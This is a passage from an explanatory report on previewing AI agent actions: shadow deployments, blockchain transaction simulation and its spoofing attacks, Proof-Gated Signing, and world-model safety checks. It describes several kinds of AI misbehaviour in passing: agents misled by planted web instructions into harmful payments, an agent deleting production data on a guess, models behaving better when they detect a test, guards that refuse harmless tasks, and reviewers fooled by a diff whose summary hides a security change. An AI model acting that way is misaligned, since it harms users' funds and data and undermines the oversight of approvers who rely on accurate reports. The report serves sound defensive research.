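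Actions the old system rarely chose also cause problems. A result with a propensity of 1% counts as 100 cases, so a few unusual customers can determine the estimate. For a sequence of actions, the simplest version of this method multiplies the weights of the steps. If the old system had a 50% chance of choosing each of the new agent's ten steps, a matching sequence counts as 1,024 cases.

Human decisions add another difficulty, because nobody knows exactly how likely an employee was to make each choice. The shop would have to estimate this from its records. The estimate could still be wrong if employees gave vouchers to people who sounded angry on the phone and the records don't mention anger.

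### Privacy and duplicate effects

Shadow mode gives customers' data to another system, and perhaps another company, before that system does anything for those customers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises that a silent trial in American medical research needs review by an ethics board, which must also assess whether the system counts as a medical device.

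For its ChatGPT replay, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allowed their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. It also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are most reliable for the remaining traffic, so they may miss mistakes that a model makes mainly with attachments.

Privacy also limits who can check the results. OpenAI notes that AI companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors had agreed to its release. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

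A shadow system can also duplicate real actions by accident. GitHub used Scientist only for reads, because new code that writes to the same database would change data that users depend on. In the shop, the logging software might intercept refunds and emails but not vouchers from a tool added last week. A customer could then receive one voucher from the employee and another from the shadow agent.

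An account that can't issue vouchers would prevent this, because the forgotten tool would return an error. The error might change what the agent does next, so the shop should exclude that case from the comparison. Even a read-only agent can use up a single-use link or slow the system down for customers. GitHub advises introducing comparisons gradually and ending them once they have served their purpose.

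## Simulating blockchain transactions before signing

Anyone can copy a public blockchain, so an agent can rehearse a payment on the copy, which it can't do with a bank's systems. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, the ledger holds balances and programs called smart contracts. Most tokens, such as the dollar-linked USDC, are smart contracts that record who owns how much. A wallet holds the owner's private key, a secret number, and uses it to sign transactions, which are instructions to send money or run a contract. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not whether the owner understood the transaction or whether an agent was tricked into requesting it.

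The network adds transactions to the ledger in blocks, about one every 12 seconds on Ethereum. Once a payment is in a block, nobody can cancel it the way a bank can. Some token issuers can freeze stolen tokens, but otherwise the victim depends on the recipient to send the money back. Until a transaction finishes, it works much like a database transaction. If a contract hits an error partway through, the network reverts all the transaction's changes and the sender loses only the fee, known as gas.

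A request to run a contract reaches the wallet as a string of bytes that few people can read. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* points out that no general method can work out what an arbitrary contract will do by analysing it. Many wallets therefore run the transaction on a copy of the blockchain first.

Simulation before signing is becoming compulsory for agents. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, launched a version for AI agents on 8 June 2026, according to Blockhead's *MetaMask Launches Agentic Wallet* (2026). This version simulates every supported Ethereum-type transaction, then scans it for known threats. It rejects malicious transactions and holds suspicious ones until the user approves them. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a mode that keeps the keys on a protected server, out of the agent's reach. In *ChainClaw* (2026), the agent replans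 if the simulation shows that a transaction is unsafe; otherwise, the system describes the transaction and its cost in plain language.

### How a simulation works

The simulator starts from the blockchain's current state and runs the transaction without sending it to the network. It then compares balances before and after, and collects any permissions the transaction gave to others. Suppose an agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token worth the same as Ethereum's own currency, ether (ETH). The preview might look like this:

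```
You send            10,000 USDC
You receive         3.98 WETH
New permissions     none
Network fee         about $1
```

Simulation protects well against what Zengo considers the greatest risk, a malicious or hacked website that proposes a harmful transaction with a legitimate contract. The site may label its button as a way to claim a reward, but the simulation will show tokens leaving the user's wallet.

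The copy of the network used for simulation has to match the live one. *TxT* (Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli, 2023) describes a contract that sends money to another contract. The transaction fails on the main Ethereum network because the second contract can't accept payments, but it succeeds on a test network where the same address belongs to an ordinary account.

Their tool, TxT, instead runs transactions on an isolated computer that stays in sync with the main network. While the user reviews the result, TxT checks for new transactions that change the contracts involved, and marks the test as expired if it finds one. It also warns the user when a contract depends on something other than earlier transactions, such as a detail of the block that will include the transaction. Ivanov and colleagues analysed 1.3 billion past transactions and found that TxT could verify 96.5% of them, meaning that it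 could reproduce their outcomes, not that they were safe.

### Contracts that recognize a simulator

A simulated transaction isn't in a real block, so the simulator has to fill in the block's details. Some simulators used fixed placeholders that would never occur on the live network. A malicious contract could check for a placeholder and produce a result that favored the user when it found one, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test.

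Zengo demonstrated this on Coinbase's wallet. The preview showed the user receiving tokens worth about $30 for about 10 cents, but the real transaction took the 10 cents and returned nothing. Users would have been safer with no preview, because the false one gave them a reason to sign. Almost every simulator Zengo inspected was vulnerable to some version of this attack. Most vendors quickly fixed it by simulating with realistic values, such as those of the previous block.

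Hu, He and Wang (2025), in *Wallet Probe*, later tested 39 popular browser extensions by comparing what they displayed with what happened on the blockchain. Ten simulated transactions, and two of these, MetaMask and Rabby, showed results that depended on artificial values. The other eight already hid results they couldn't predict, and MetaMask and Rabby began doing the same after Hu and colleagues reported the problem. Users get no preview of those transactions, but at least they aren't misled.

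Among contracts deployed between January and November 2024, Hu and colleagues found 26 whose payments or calls to other contracts depended on such values. They searched for a pattern in the code, so some of the 26 may not have been traps. Honest contracts can be unpredictable too. *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly* (Persson, 2024) lists randomness among the causes of wrong previews. For example, one simulated run of a lottery can't show who will win the real one.

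### Checking the simulation provider

Most wallets send the transaction to an outside company and display whatever result it returns, according to *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. If a thief took over the company's servers, the preview could show a donation of 50,000 USDC to a charity while the real transaction emptied the account.

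The post proposes that the wallet check the data and run the simulation itself:

1. The wallet asks a provider which accounts and stored values the transaction will read.
2. It asks several independent providers for the state root, a hash of the blockchain's entire state, and stops unless they all give the same one.
3. It requests a proof for each value, which is a chain of hashes linking the value to the state root. A false value would lead to a different root.
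4. It runs the transaction on the user's own device with the verified values.

One reader asked why the wallet couldn't just have several providers run the simulation and compare their results. The answer was that few providers publicly offer the necessary tracing, while most can supply the proofs. Another reader described Colibri, which verifies the state root using signatures from the computers that maintain the blockchain. With Colibri, a thief who took over the wallet's chosen providers would still have to defeat the network's own agreement process or forge a proof.

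In the design's first step, a dishonest provider could leave out a value that matters. The developers plan to detect this by checking whether the simulation read anything unverified. Because the design requires unanimous agreement, one provider's outage can block the preview. The proofs also establish the state at only one block, while the real transaction will run in a later one.

### When the state changes after the simulation

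In January 2025, someone lost 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000, on a website that offered a small payment to anyone who claimed it. According to Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, the wallet's simulation correctly showed a tiny amount of ETH arriving. The attackers then changed the contract's state, so when the victim signed about 30 seconds later, the same transaction emptied the wallet.

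Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets show the age of a simulation and repeat it before important actions. Repeating it just before signing would probably have revealed this theft, because the blockchain's state had already changed. But a signed transaction must still wait for a block, and other transactions in that block may run first and change the result. All ten simulating extensions in the study by Hu and colleagues were exposed to this problem.

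Exchanges are a common target. Suppose a trader sees the agent's swap waiting and buys WETH first, which pushes up the price. The agent receives 3.70 WETH instead of 3.98, and the trader sells at a profit right after. This is called a sandwich attack, and the simulation can't show it because it runs before the trader buys.

A simulator can try to predict the next block. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) collects waiting transactions, sorts them by fee, and simulates the user's transaction after various combinations of them. It warns the user if the transaction fails in too many of these simulations. This can reveal competition from transactions that are already visible, but not from one that an attacker sends later or keeps private.

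Another approach is to accept that the state may change and limit which results are acceptable. Most exchange contracts let the sender set a minimum, such as "cancel unless I receive at least 3.94 WETH". This is a post-condition, a requirement on the result that software checks at commit, cancelling the action if the result doesn't meet it. But the agent normally chooses the minimum, and an agent that has read an attacker's instructions may set it to zero.

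### How Proof-Gated Signing sets limits

Proof-Gated Signing, the system Ghosh proposes, takes that choice away from the agent. A separate program, the guard, controls the key and works out post-conditions for the whole wallet. The owner sets a policy that limits the loss on each transaction:

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

V is the value leaving the wallet, apart from payments to approved payees. L is the part of V that doesn't come back as other assets. The formula allows for ordinary trading costs but not for giving money away. Total losses in one session also may not exceed $5,000.

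For each proposed transaction, or batch of transactions, the guard does the following:

1. It simulates the batch on a local copy and records the effects.
2. It refuses if the simulation fails, if money goes to a personal account that isn't on the owner's list, if an untrusted contract keeps permission to spend tokens, if a contract the wallet owns changes hands, or if tokens without a known price move in or out.
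3. It checks the loss limit at every price within 0.5% of the current one. A solver, which is a program that either proves a condition or finds a counterexample, does this step.
4. It sets the post-conditions. The wallet may send no more than in the simulation and must receive at least 99% of what the simulation showed. Its other priced assets may not decrease.
5. The solver checks that every result within these limits satisfies the policy. If not, the guard raises the 99% to 100% and tries again, then refuses if the proof still fails.
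6. The guard signs, and the wallet runs the batch and its post-conditions together. If any condition fails, the whole batch reverts.

In the swap above, the agent sends 10,000 USDC and the simulation shows 3.98 WETH coming back. At $2,500 each, the WETH is worth $9,950. The guard requires at least 99% of 3.98, or 3.9402 WETH. The worst case for the policy is that the wallet receives only this minimum while USDC is worth $1.005 and WETH $2,487.50:

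L = 10,000 × 1.005 − 3.9402 × 2,487.50 = $248.75

Limit = 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 = $326.50

The loss is within the limit, so the guard signs. If a sandwich attack would leave the agent with 3.70 WETH, the wallet cancels the swap and loses only the gas fee. If the state changes slightly and the agent gets 3.95 WETH, the swap goes through and the owner has $75 less than the preview showed. At current prices, an attacker could take at most $99.50 this way, the value of the 1% tolerance.

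Ghosh proves that if the solver has approved the limits and the wallet completes the batch, the actual result satisfies the loss policy no matter what changed after the simulation. No other transaction can run between the wallet's first and last balance measurements, because both belong to the same transaction. The theorem assumes that real prices stay within the 0.5% band, that token contracts report balances honestly, and that the agent can't use the key directly. It also doesn't protect the user if the policy allows too much loss.

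### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity, with ten variants of each. An attack counted as successful if money reached the attacker or was destroyed, or if the attacker gained ownership of the wallet's vault.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Total taken or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
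| List of permitted contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without checks on payees' receipts | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

With post-conditions, the transaction reverted in 40 of the 50 drift attacks that simulation alone had missed. In the other ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the waiting transaction but found no profitable trade within them. Trading fees helped prevent a profit, and a larger tolerance or a different market could make one possible.

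Ten drift attacks show why the guard also checks what payees receive. The attacker controlled a token that deducts a fee from each payment, and raised the fee after the simulation. The wallet sent the expected amount, so its balance looked right, but the payee received only 10–70% of it. Ghosh's first version missed the shortfall because it treated the amount sent as the amount received. An independent audit found the mistake.

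All nine failures came from one kind of attack, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps that each lost about 1.8%, below the 3% limit for a single swap. The session budget kept the loss below $4,800, compared with as much as $10,800 without a guard, but a new session would start with a new budget.

The budget also blocks harmless transactions, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. When Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, three of them reached the budget before the end. The guard also blocks some large swaps. A $100,000 swap that costs 2.5% is within the 3% limit at current prices, but at the edge of the price band it counts as a loss of $3,487.50, which is over the limit of $3,040.

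Ghosh designed both the system and the tests, so 93.6% isn't an estimate of how well the system would do against real thieves. The ten variants of each attack differ mainly in their amounts, and the overall rate depends heavily on which attacks Ghosh included; without the series of small losses, it would have been 100%. The tests also used simplified contracts, and nobody has measured how often the results of real transactions differ between simulation and execution. The theorem is stronger evidence than the percentage, as long as its assumptions hold.

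The extra checks used a median of about 41,000 units of gas, which Ghosh values at roughly $1 when fees are moderate. The guard's decision typically took less than a fifth of a second.

### A clean simulation can mislead a reviewer

Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the scenarios. In the first test, the model saw the user's task and a readable version of the proposed transactions. In the second, it also saw the simulated effects. It stopped 58.3% of the attacks in each test, but not the same ones.

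The simulation helped with an exchange contract that advertised fair prices but paid out 1% of what it owed. The model stopped one of five such attacks without the simulation and all five with it. With the simulation, the model also approved 98% of harmless transactions, up from 85%.

Another attack used an exchange contract whose owner could replace its code. The simulation ran before the replacement, so everything looked normal. The model approved two of the five attacks without the simulation and all five with it. There were only five cases, but a plausible explanation is that the simulation accurately showed the model a state that no longer existed when the transaction ran. Showing when the simulation ran and which contracts can change afterwards might reduce this false confidence, though Ghosh didn't test this.

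The model flagged some risks that a simulation can't show. When given only the transactions, it objected in all five sandwich attacks that the agent had set no minimum amount to receive from a large swap. Proof-Gated Signing doesn't check whether a transaction suits the user's request, so the two kinds of review could be used together.

Neither version of the review stopped deposits to a fake bridge, a service that claims to move assets to another blockchain. The guard blocked them because money left and nothing came back. It would block deposits to a real bridge for the same reason, so the owner would have to add trusted bridges to a list.

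### Post-conditions in real wallets

MetaMask now offers a similar feature called enforced simulations. According to MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?*, the wallet adds a check that reverts the transaction if the real result doesn't match the preview. Its browser extension does this by default when a smart account (a wallet run by a contract) interacts with an untrusted contract. Enforcement should stop the tricks that Zengo and Scam Sniffer described. It could also limit the harm from a dishonest simulation provider if the wallet enforces the same result it displayed.

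MetaMask describes the match as guaranteed, but the preview covers changes in the user's token balances, and a balance check can mislead. Consensys Diligence's *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (2024), an audit of related software, warned that a second operation might change the balance between the check's two measurements. For example, if two orders each require the wallet to gain 100 tokens, a single deposit of 100 might satisfy both.

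*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing Ethereum so that a post-condition can inspect every balance, stored value and piece of contract code that a transaction changed. Wallets wouldn't need a separate measurement for each asset. The proposal is still a draft, and Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues warn that a check that covers too little can give users false confidence. The limits should also be fixed when the user signs, because if a check looks up a price at the end of the transaction, the transaction may already have manipulated it.

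Even a complete check applies only to the transaction being checked. Forshtat and colleagues note that it can't stop someone from using a permission the wallet granted earlier, or control what happens when a transfer finishes later on another blockchain.

### Signatures that grant lasting authority

Some signatures let somebody else move money later. An approval, for instance, gives a spender an allowance, the right to take up to a set amount of a token. A permit creates the same allowance from a signed message that anyone can submit to the token contract. Simulating a permit shows no change in the owner's balance, because nobody has spent the allowance yet.

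*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying a coffee subscription for at most 25 USDC by Friday. The wallet receives a permit with the right merchant, the right amount and a Friday deadline. But the deadline limits only when somebody can submit the permit. The resulting allowance doesn't expire, and the merchant can send the money to any address. A thief who steals the merchant's key next month can take the 25 USDC if the allowance is still unspent. Every detail on the screen is correct, unlike in the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, where the signers' screens showed a different transaction from the one they signed.

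You and colleagues carried out such an attack on a test blockchain with a permit for 285.09 USDC:

| Time after signing | What happened |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The attacker submitted the permit, creating the allowance |
| 30.8 hours | The permit's deadline passed, with no effect on the allowance |
| 46.4 hours | The buyer's authorization for the purchase expired |
| 31.9 days | The attacker used the allowance to take all 285.09 USDC |

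A simulation tests one use of a signature, but the buyer needs to know that every possible use is acceptable. You et al. call the full set of transfers that a signature makes possible its authority closure. Their program, Closure, works out who could receive money, how much in total and during what period, then compares this with what the buyer approved. For a purchase with a fixed payee, limit and end date, the signature has to restrict all three. A permit can't do this, whatever values the agent fills in, but some other kinds of signed payment can because they name the recipient and expire after a set time.

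The researchers generated 2,130 signed objects, tried to misuse each one, and found that 1,680 allowed a transfer the buyer hadn't authorized. Simulating the intended payment failed to catch 840 of these. Adding a check for new or leftover allowances reduced the misses to 630, but also blocked 60 legitimate objects that prepare a wallet for later payments. The remaining misses included payments that stayed valid for too long and agents that signed the same payment twice after a retry. Permission to spend $10 a day can also look harmless when only one day is simulated, although it allows $70 over a week.

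Closure rejected all 1,680 unauthorized objects and accepted the other 450, in a few millionths of a second each. The 50% failure rate for simulation reflects the mix of faults that You and colleagues chose, not how often agents request bad signatures. They also wrote Closure and most of the attacks. As a partial check, they used a separate testing tool to generate its own sequences of actions for 71 of the objects. It found violations in 49 of the 56 unauthorized objects and in none that Closure had accepted.

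Closure relies on a list of contracts with known behaviour and rejects signatures that depend on any others. It also needs the buyer's limits stated precisely, with the merchant's address rather than just a name. You et al. recommend that wallets describe the authority a signature grants. For the coffee permit, the wallet would warn that whoever holds the permit can send up to 25 USDC to any address, with no time limit.

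## Predicting an action's effects with a language model

When an agent can't try an action first, it can preview the effects only by predicting them. An agent about to click "Confirm" on a hotel's website can't copy the hotel's server to try the click there first, and many services have no test mode. An agent can easily show the full text of an email before sending it to a stranger, but it can't test whether the stranger will ignore it, forward it or treat it as a binding offer.

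Researchers call a program that makes such predictions a world model. It takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state:

ŝ = g(s, a)

This is g in the earlier notation. For a web agent, s could be the text of the page and a could be a click. A language model can predict an action's effects without special training because its general training text describes many websites, programs and commands.

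### Choosing among predicted outcomes

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday. The agent proposes several actions, and the world model predicts the result of each. A scorer, often the same language model, then rates the results. This is an invented example:

| Proposed action | Predicted result | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Change dates" | A calendar opens with Friday selected | 8 |
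| Email the hotel | The hotel replies within a day | 5 |
| Click "Cancel booking" | The site cancels the booking and refunds the card | 3 |

The agent clicks "Change dates", reads the real page and starts again. If every score were low, it could stop and ask the user.

Looking further ahead takes many more predictions. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that might consider four actions at each step and look three steps ahead. A full search would then make 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predictions before the agent acts.

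ToolEmu (2023), an early use of language models to predict tool results, imitated tools so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building each one. WebDreamer, first released in 2024, let an agent use predictions to make its own decisions. It raised a GPT-4o web agent's success rate on one benchmark from 26% to 37%, according to *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026). *R-WoM* (2025) used predictions several steps ahead for agents that operate a computer, where many actions are irreversible or hard to undo. In 2026, several groups used world models, which predict the effects of actions, as safety checks.

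### Predictors as safety checks

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) checks each action of a computer-use agent against a list of safety rules. A language model predicts how the action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task, then identifies any rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action. In one case, an agent proposes upgrading the computer's own version of Python to get a project running. The upgrade would solve the immediate problem but break other programs that need the old version.

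With SafePred, the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the rules rose from 87% to 99% on one benchmark and from 55% to 98% on WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in recorded WASP runs. The evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement is weaker. A guard that judged only the current state achieved 93% compliance on WASP, and on tasks chosen for their long-term risks, the agent complied 93% of the time without any guard.

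SafePred also did much worse when a rival group tested it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that SafePred caught only 15–38% of unsafe runs on four other benchmarks and stopped 44% of safe runs on one of them. Each check took 7 to 19 seconds.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds because it doesn't write its predictions in words. A small network keeps a numerical summary of the run, predicts how the next action will change it, and estimates the danger. DreamGuard can therefore raise an alarm, but it can't give an approver a description of what would happen. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and stopped 3.7% of safe ones. Every false-alarm rate reported for that benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, so 3.7% may be a single run. On the other three benchmarks, it caught 74–77% of unsafe runs and stopped 10–29% of safe ones.

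Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, present a check for agents that use a phone. SeerGuard first screens the user's request, then describes the screen that each tap would lead to and labels the tap safe or unsafe. Its model answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83% for people. The paper combines harmful completions and needless refusals into weighted scores, but solving for the two rates gives:

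| Agent | Risky tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks refused, without and with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but agents using it refused roughly a fifth of harmless tasks. Its training data may partly explain these refusals. In one training example, the user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, but clicking the checkout button is labeled unsafe.

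Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements: no predictions, predictions the agent could request, and a compulsory check that could block any action. These are the safety scores on office-type tasks, where 100 is best:

| Agent | No predictions | On request | Compulsory | Change in task completion with the compulsory check |
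|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | −4.7 |

Optional predictions made little consistent difference, partly because agents requested them in fewer than half of runs. The compulsory check helped all four agents but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In simulated household tasks, however, the check raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents.

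Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanations Qwen received with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. They conclude that safety gains needn't come from using the prediction's content. However, this version kept the predictor's original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the check could still block the same kinds of action. Reversing the verdicts as well produced a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7, and an agent that completes so few tasks has few chances to break a rule.

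### What an agent learns from its own predictions

WebDreamer's designers credited its success to the language model's knowledge of how websites behave. Chen and Chen tested that explanation in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. They could grade every choice because software can calculate the shortest solution from any position in the game.

They collected 1,590 decisions with four possible actions each, one of which couldn't be carried out, such as taking an object from a place the agent had left. A language model wrote a note predicting each action's result, then rated each action from 1 to 9 after reading its note. The researchers kept this procedure fixed and changed only the notes. The first row shows how often the models chose a best action without notes, and the others show the change in percentage points:

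| Note | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The action's purpose, with no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Its prediction for a different action | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| Its prediction, with executability corrected | +5.2 | +2.1 | +2.3 |
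| The true result, with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| The true result, with newly seen objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| The true result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The neutral text tests whether extra text alone helps, and the statement of purpose tests whether describing the action is enough. The swapped and misplaced notes test whether the model uses what it reads. It clearly does, since true notes improve its performance and false ones reduce it, but its own predictions made almost no difference.

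To find out why, Chen and Chen scored each prediction's fidelity on executability and content. Executability is whether the prediction and the game agree that the action takes effect. Content is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the objects the prediction reveals and those the game reveals. All three models scored only 0.16 to 0.18 on content, but this had little effect on their choices, and executability mattered far more. Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail, while Qwen and Gemma did so for about a quarter.

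In one decision, Llama was standing at a bin that held the CD it needed. Without notes, it correctly rated taking the CD (7.34) above going to the bin (6.82), where it already was. It then predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, although the actual result was "Nothing happens." This prediction raised the useless move's rating to 7.47, just above the rating for taking the CD without notes.

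Every model made better choices when information from the game was used to correct its predictions about which actions were possible, as the table shows. Asking the models to check this themselves didn't reliably improve their choices. They became much better at recognizing actions that would fail, but Llama also began rejecting a quarter of the possible ones, and the two larger models were already avoiding most of the failures they recognized.

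Predictions helped when they contained knowledge that the model reading them lacked. Qwen's notes raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama's notes lowered Qwen's by 3.3 points. Qwen's notes didn't help Gemma, whose knowledge was already about equal to Qwen's.

The results were different over whole games. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% when the notes contained its own predictions, and 88.8% when they contained the true results. The predictions were still poor. When Qwen followed one to an object it wanted, the object was there only 32% of the time, though that was twice the usual rate. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that predictions mostly restate what the model already believes. This helps over a long game because it puts the relevant memory next to each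 choice. Gemma gained less. It solved 76.9% of games with its predictions, about the same as the 77.6% it solved by taking its first choice of action.

The study covers one simple game, three fairly small open models and predictions of a single step, so larger models on real websites may behave differently. It also measures whether predictions help the agent choose. A prediction that only restates the agent's beliefs could still inform an approver who doesn't know them.

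### How errors accumulate

Prediction errors compound, as an interceptor's invented replies do. If a model predicts each step with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of predicting all 20 steps of a task correctly.

Prediction errors tend to cluster, because one false belief, such as that a hotel refunds every cancellation, can cause errors in several steps of the same task. In the extreme case, a model could get every step right in 95% of tasks and every step wrong in the rest. Its accuracy per step would be 95%, and 95% of its 20-step predictions would be entirely correct, which is much higher than if its errors were independent.

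Real chains can also do worse than 36%. A figure like 95% often comes from tests that start each prediction from the true state, as in EnvSimBench. In a chain, each prediction starts from the previous one, so after a mistake at step 3, the later predictions may describe a situation that never arises. The model may also have to guess what the agent will do next. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, several models became much worse at spotting risky actions after the first step.

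Holt and colleagues give a standard bound on the cost of such errors. If δ is the error in predicting one step, it can reduce the value of the agent's plan by an amount proportional to

δ / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much weight later results get, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Increasing that number from 10 to 20 therefore makes the bound four times as large. The bound describes the worst case, and many errors, such as a wrong guess about a page's layout, are harmless.

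Choosing the action with the best predicted result adds a bias. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimization can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Llama's trip to the bin is a small example. The more actions an agent compares, the more likely it is that the model is too optimistic about at least one of them.

An agent can limit how much its prediction errors accumulate by predicting one step, taking it, and checking the real result before predicting the next. This works for browsing, but it offers no protection if the next step is irreversible.

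### What predictors miss

In the hotel example, the model can't know from the page whether the hotel has a room on Saturday. In ALFWorld, true results helped most when the state was hidden in this way. When the best move was to look somewhere new, true results raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −3 and +2.

The hotel may also have a rule that changing the dates cancels a discount. Business software has many such rules. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that assigns equipment to an employee. The employee then has more than three items, so an automatic workflow lowers their security clearance. That triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees only a message that its assignment succeeded.

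Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, measured how well models predict such chains. They scored each model by the number of changes it predicted correctly, as a share of all the changes that were predicted or actually happened. Four leading models scored 38–42% when they could read the company's rules and only 10–11% when they couldn't. Training Qwen3.5-27B on examples from other simulated companies raised its score from 40% to 51% with the rules, but only from 9.8% to 10.6% without them. An agent should therefore read the rules first where it can, though a visitor to a hotel's website, for example, usually can't see them.

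A model can miss every rare failure and still score well. If 2% of payments fail, a model that always predicts success is right 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with risky actions, where models with high overall accuracy often missed many risks.

A predictor that relies on the same assumptions as the agent will repeat its mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked the same model for a prediction, the model would probably have answered that production was safe. Using another model helps only if that model has knowledge the agent lacks. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen predictions from Gemini or DeepSeek, the compulsory check raised Qwen's safety score by about 3 to 4 points, compared with 8 points when Qwen used its own predictions.

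### When a rough warning is still useful

A prediction can be useful even if it is incomplete. If an agent is about to send an email that can't be recalled, a warning that it reveals a customer's address helps even if the model can't predict the reply. The results above give this some support. SeerGuard prevented most harmful completions on its benchmark, and the compulsory check improved all four agents on office-type tasks. Zhao and colleagues also tried running each of Qwen's actions in a sandbox and reporting the actual result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for predictions. Prediction therefore did about as well as a computed preview, though this test covered a single agent and the sandbox tested only one action at a time.

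An agent or a person may mistakenly take the absence of a warning as proof of safety. In one of the recorded runs, the predictor reported no risk and the agent went ahead without checking further. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* notes that a confidently wrong predictor can be worse than having no predictor.

The usefulness of the warnings also depends on how common harm is. On a benchmark of data leaks and similar security problems, DreamGuard caught 77.2% of unsafe runs and stopped 9.8% of safe ones. If it had the same rates in a company where 10 of every 1,000 runs are unsafe, it would stop about 105 of every 1,000 runs, including 8 of the unsafe ones, and miss the other 2. Having a person review 105 runs may be worthwhile to prevent 8 unsafe ones, but if every alarm cancels the task, the company also loses 97 safe runs.

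## Computed previews and previews written by the model

An approver usually judges an action by what the approval screen shows. A preview is computed if software derived its text and numbers from the action or from a trial run, and model-written if a language model composed them. Zhong and colleagues found that many approval prompts have neither kind of preview and show only the command.

### Four displays of one change

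Suppose a shop asks an agent to rename the variable `user_id` to `account_id` throughout its website's code. The agent edits 14 files, replacing 106 lines, and in one line it also changes `and` to `or`. A raw diff, which lists every removed and added line, would include this:

```
auth/login.py
- def login_ok(session, user_id):
-     return session.user_id == user_id and not session.expired
+ def login_ok(session, account_id):
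+     return session.account_id == account_id or not session.expired
```

The old check required a login session to belong to the account and to be unexpired. The new check requires only one of these, so any logged-in customer can open anyone else's account.

Software could compute a structured summary from the diff and a test run:

```
Files changed    14 (auth 1, orders 6, reports 4, tests 3)
Files deleted    0
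Lines            106 removed, 106 added
Tests            212 passed, 0 failed
```

A second language model might read the diff and write, "Renames `user_id` to `account_id` in 14 files. Behaviour is unchanged." Before starting, the agent itself might have written, "I'll rename `user_id` everywhere. Logins and orders will work as before."

Only the diff contains the error, and an approver could easily miss it there because the line had to change anyway and looks much like the 105 others.

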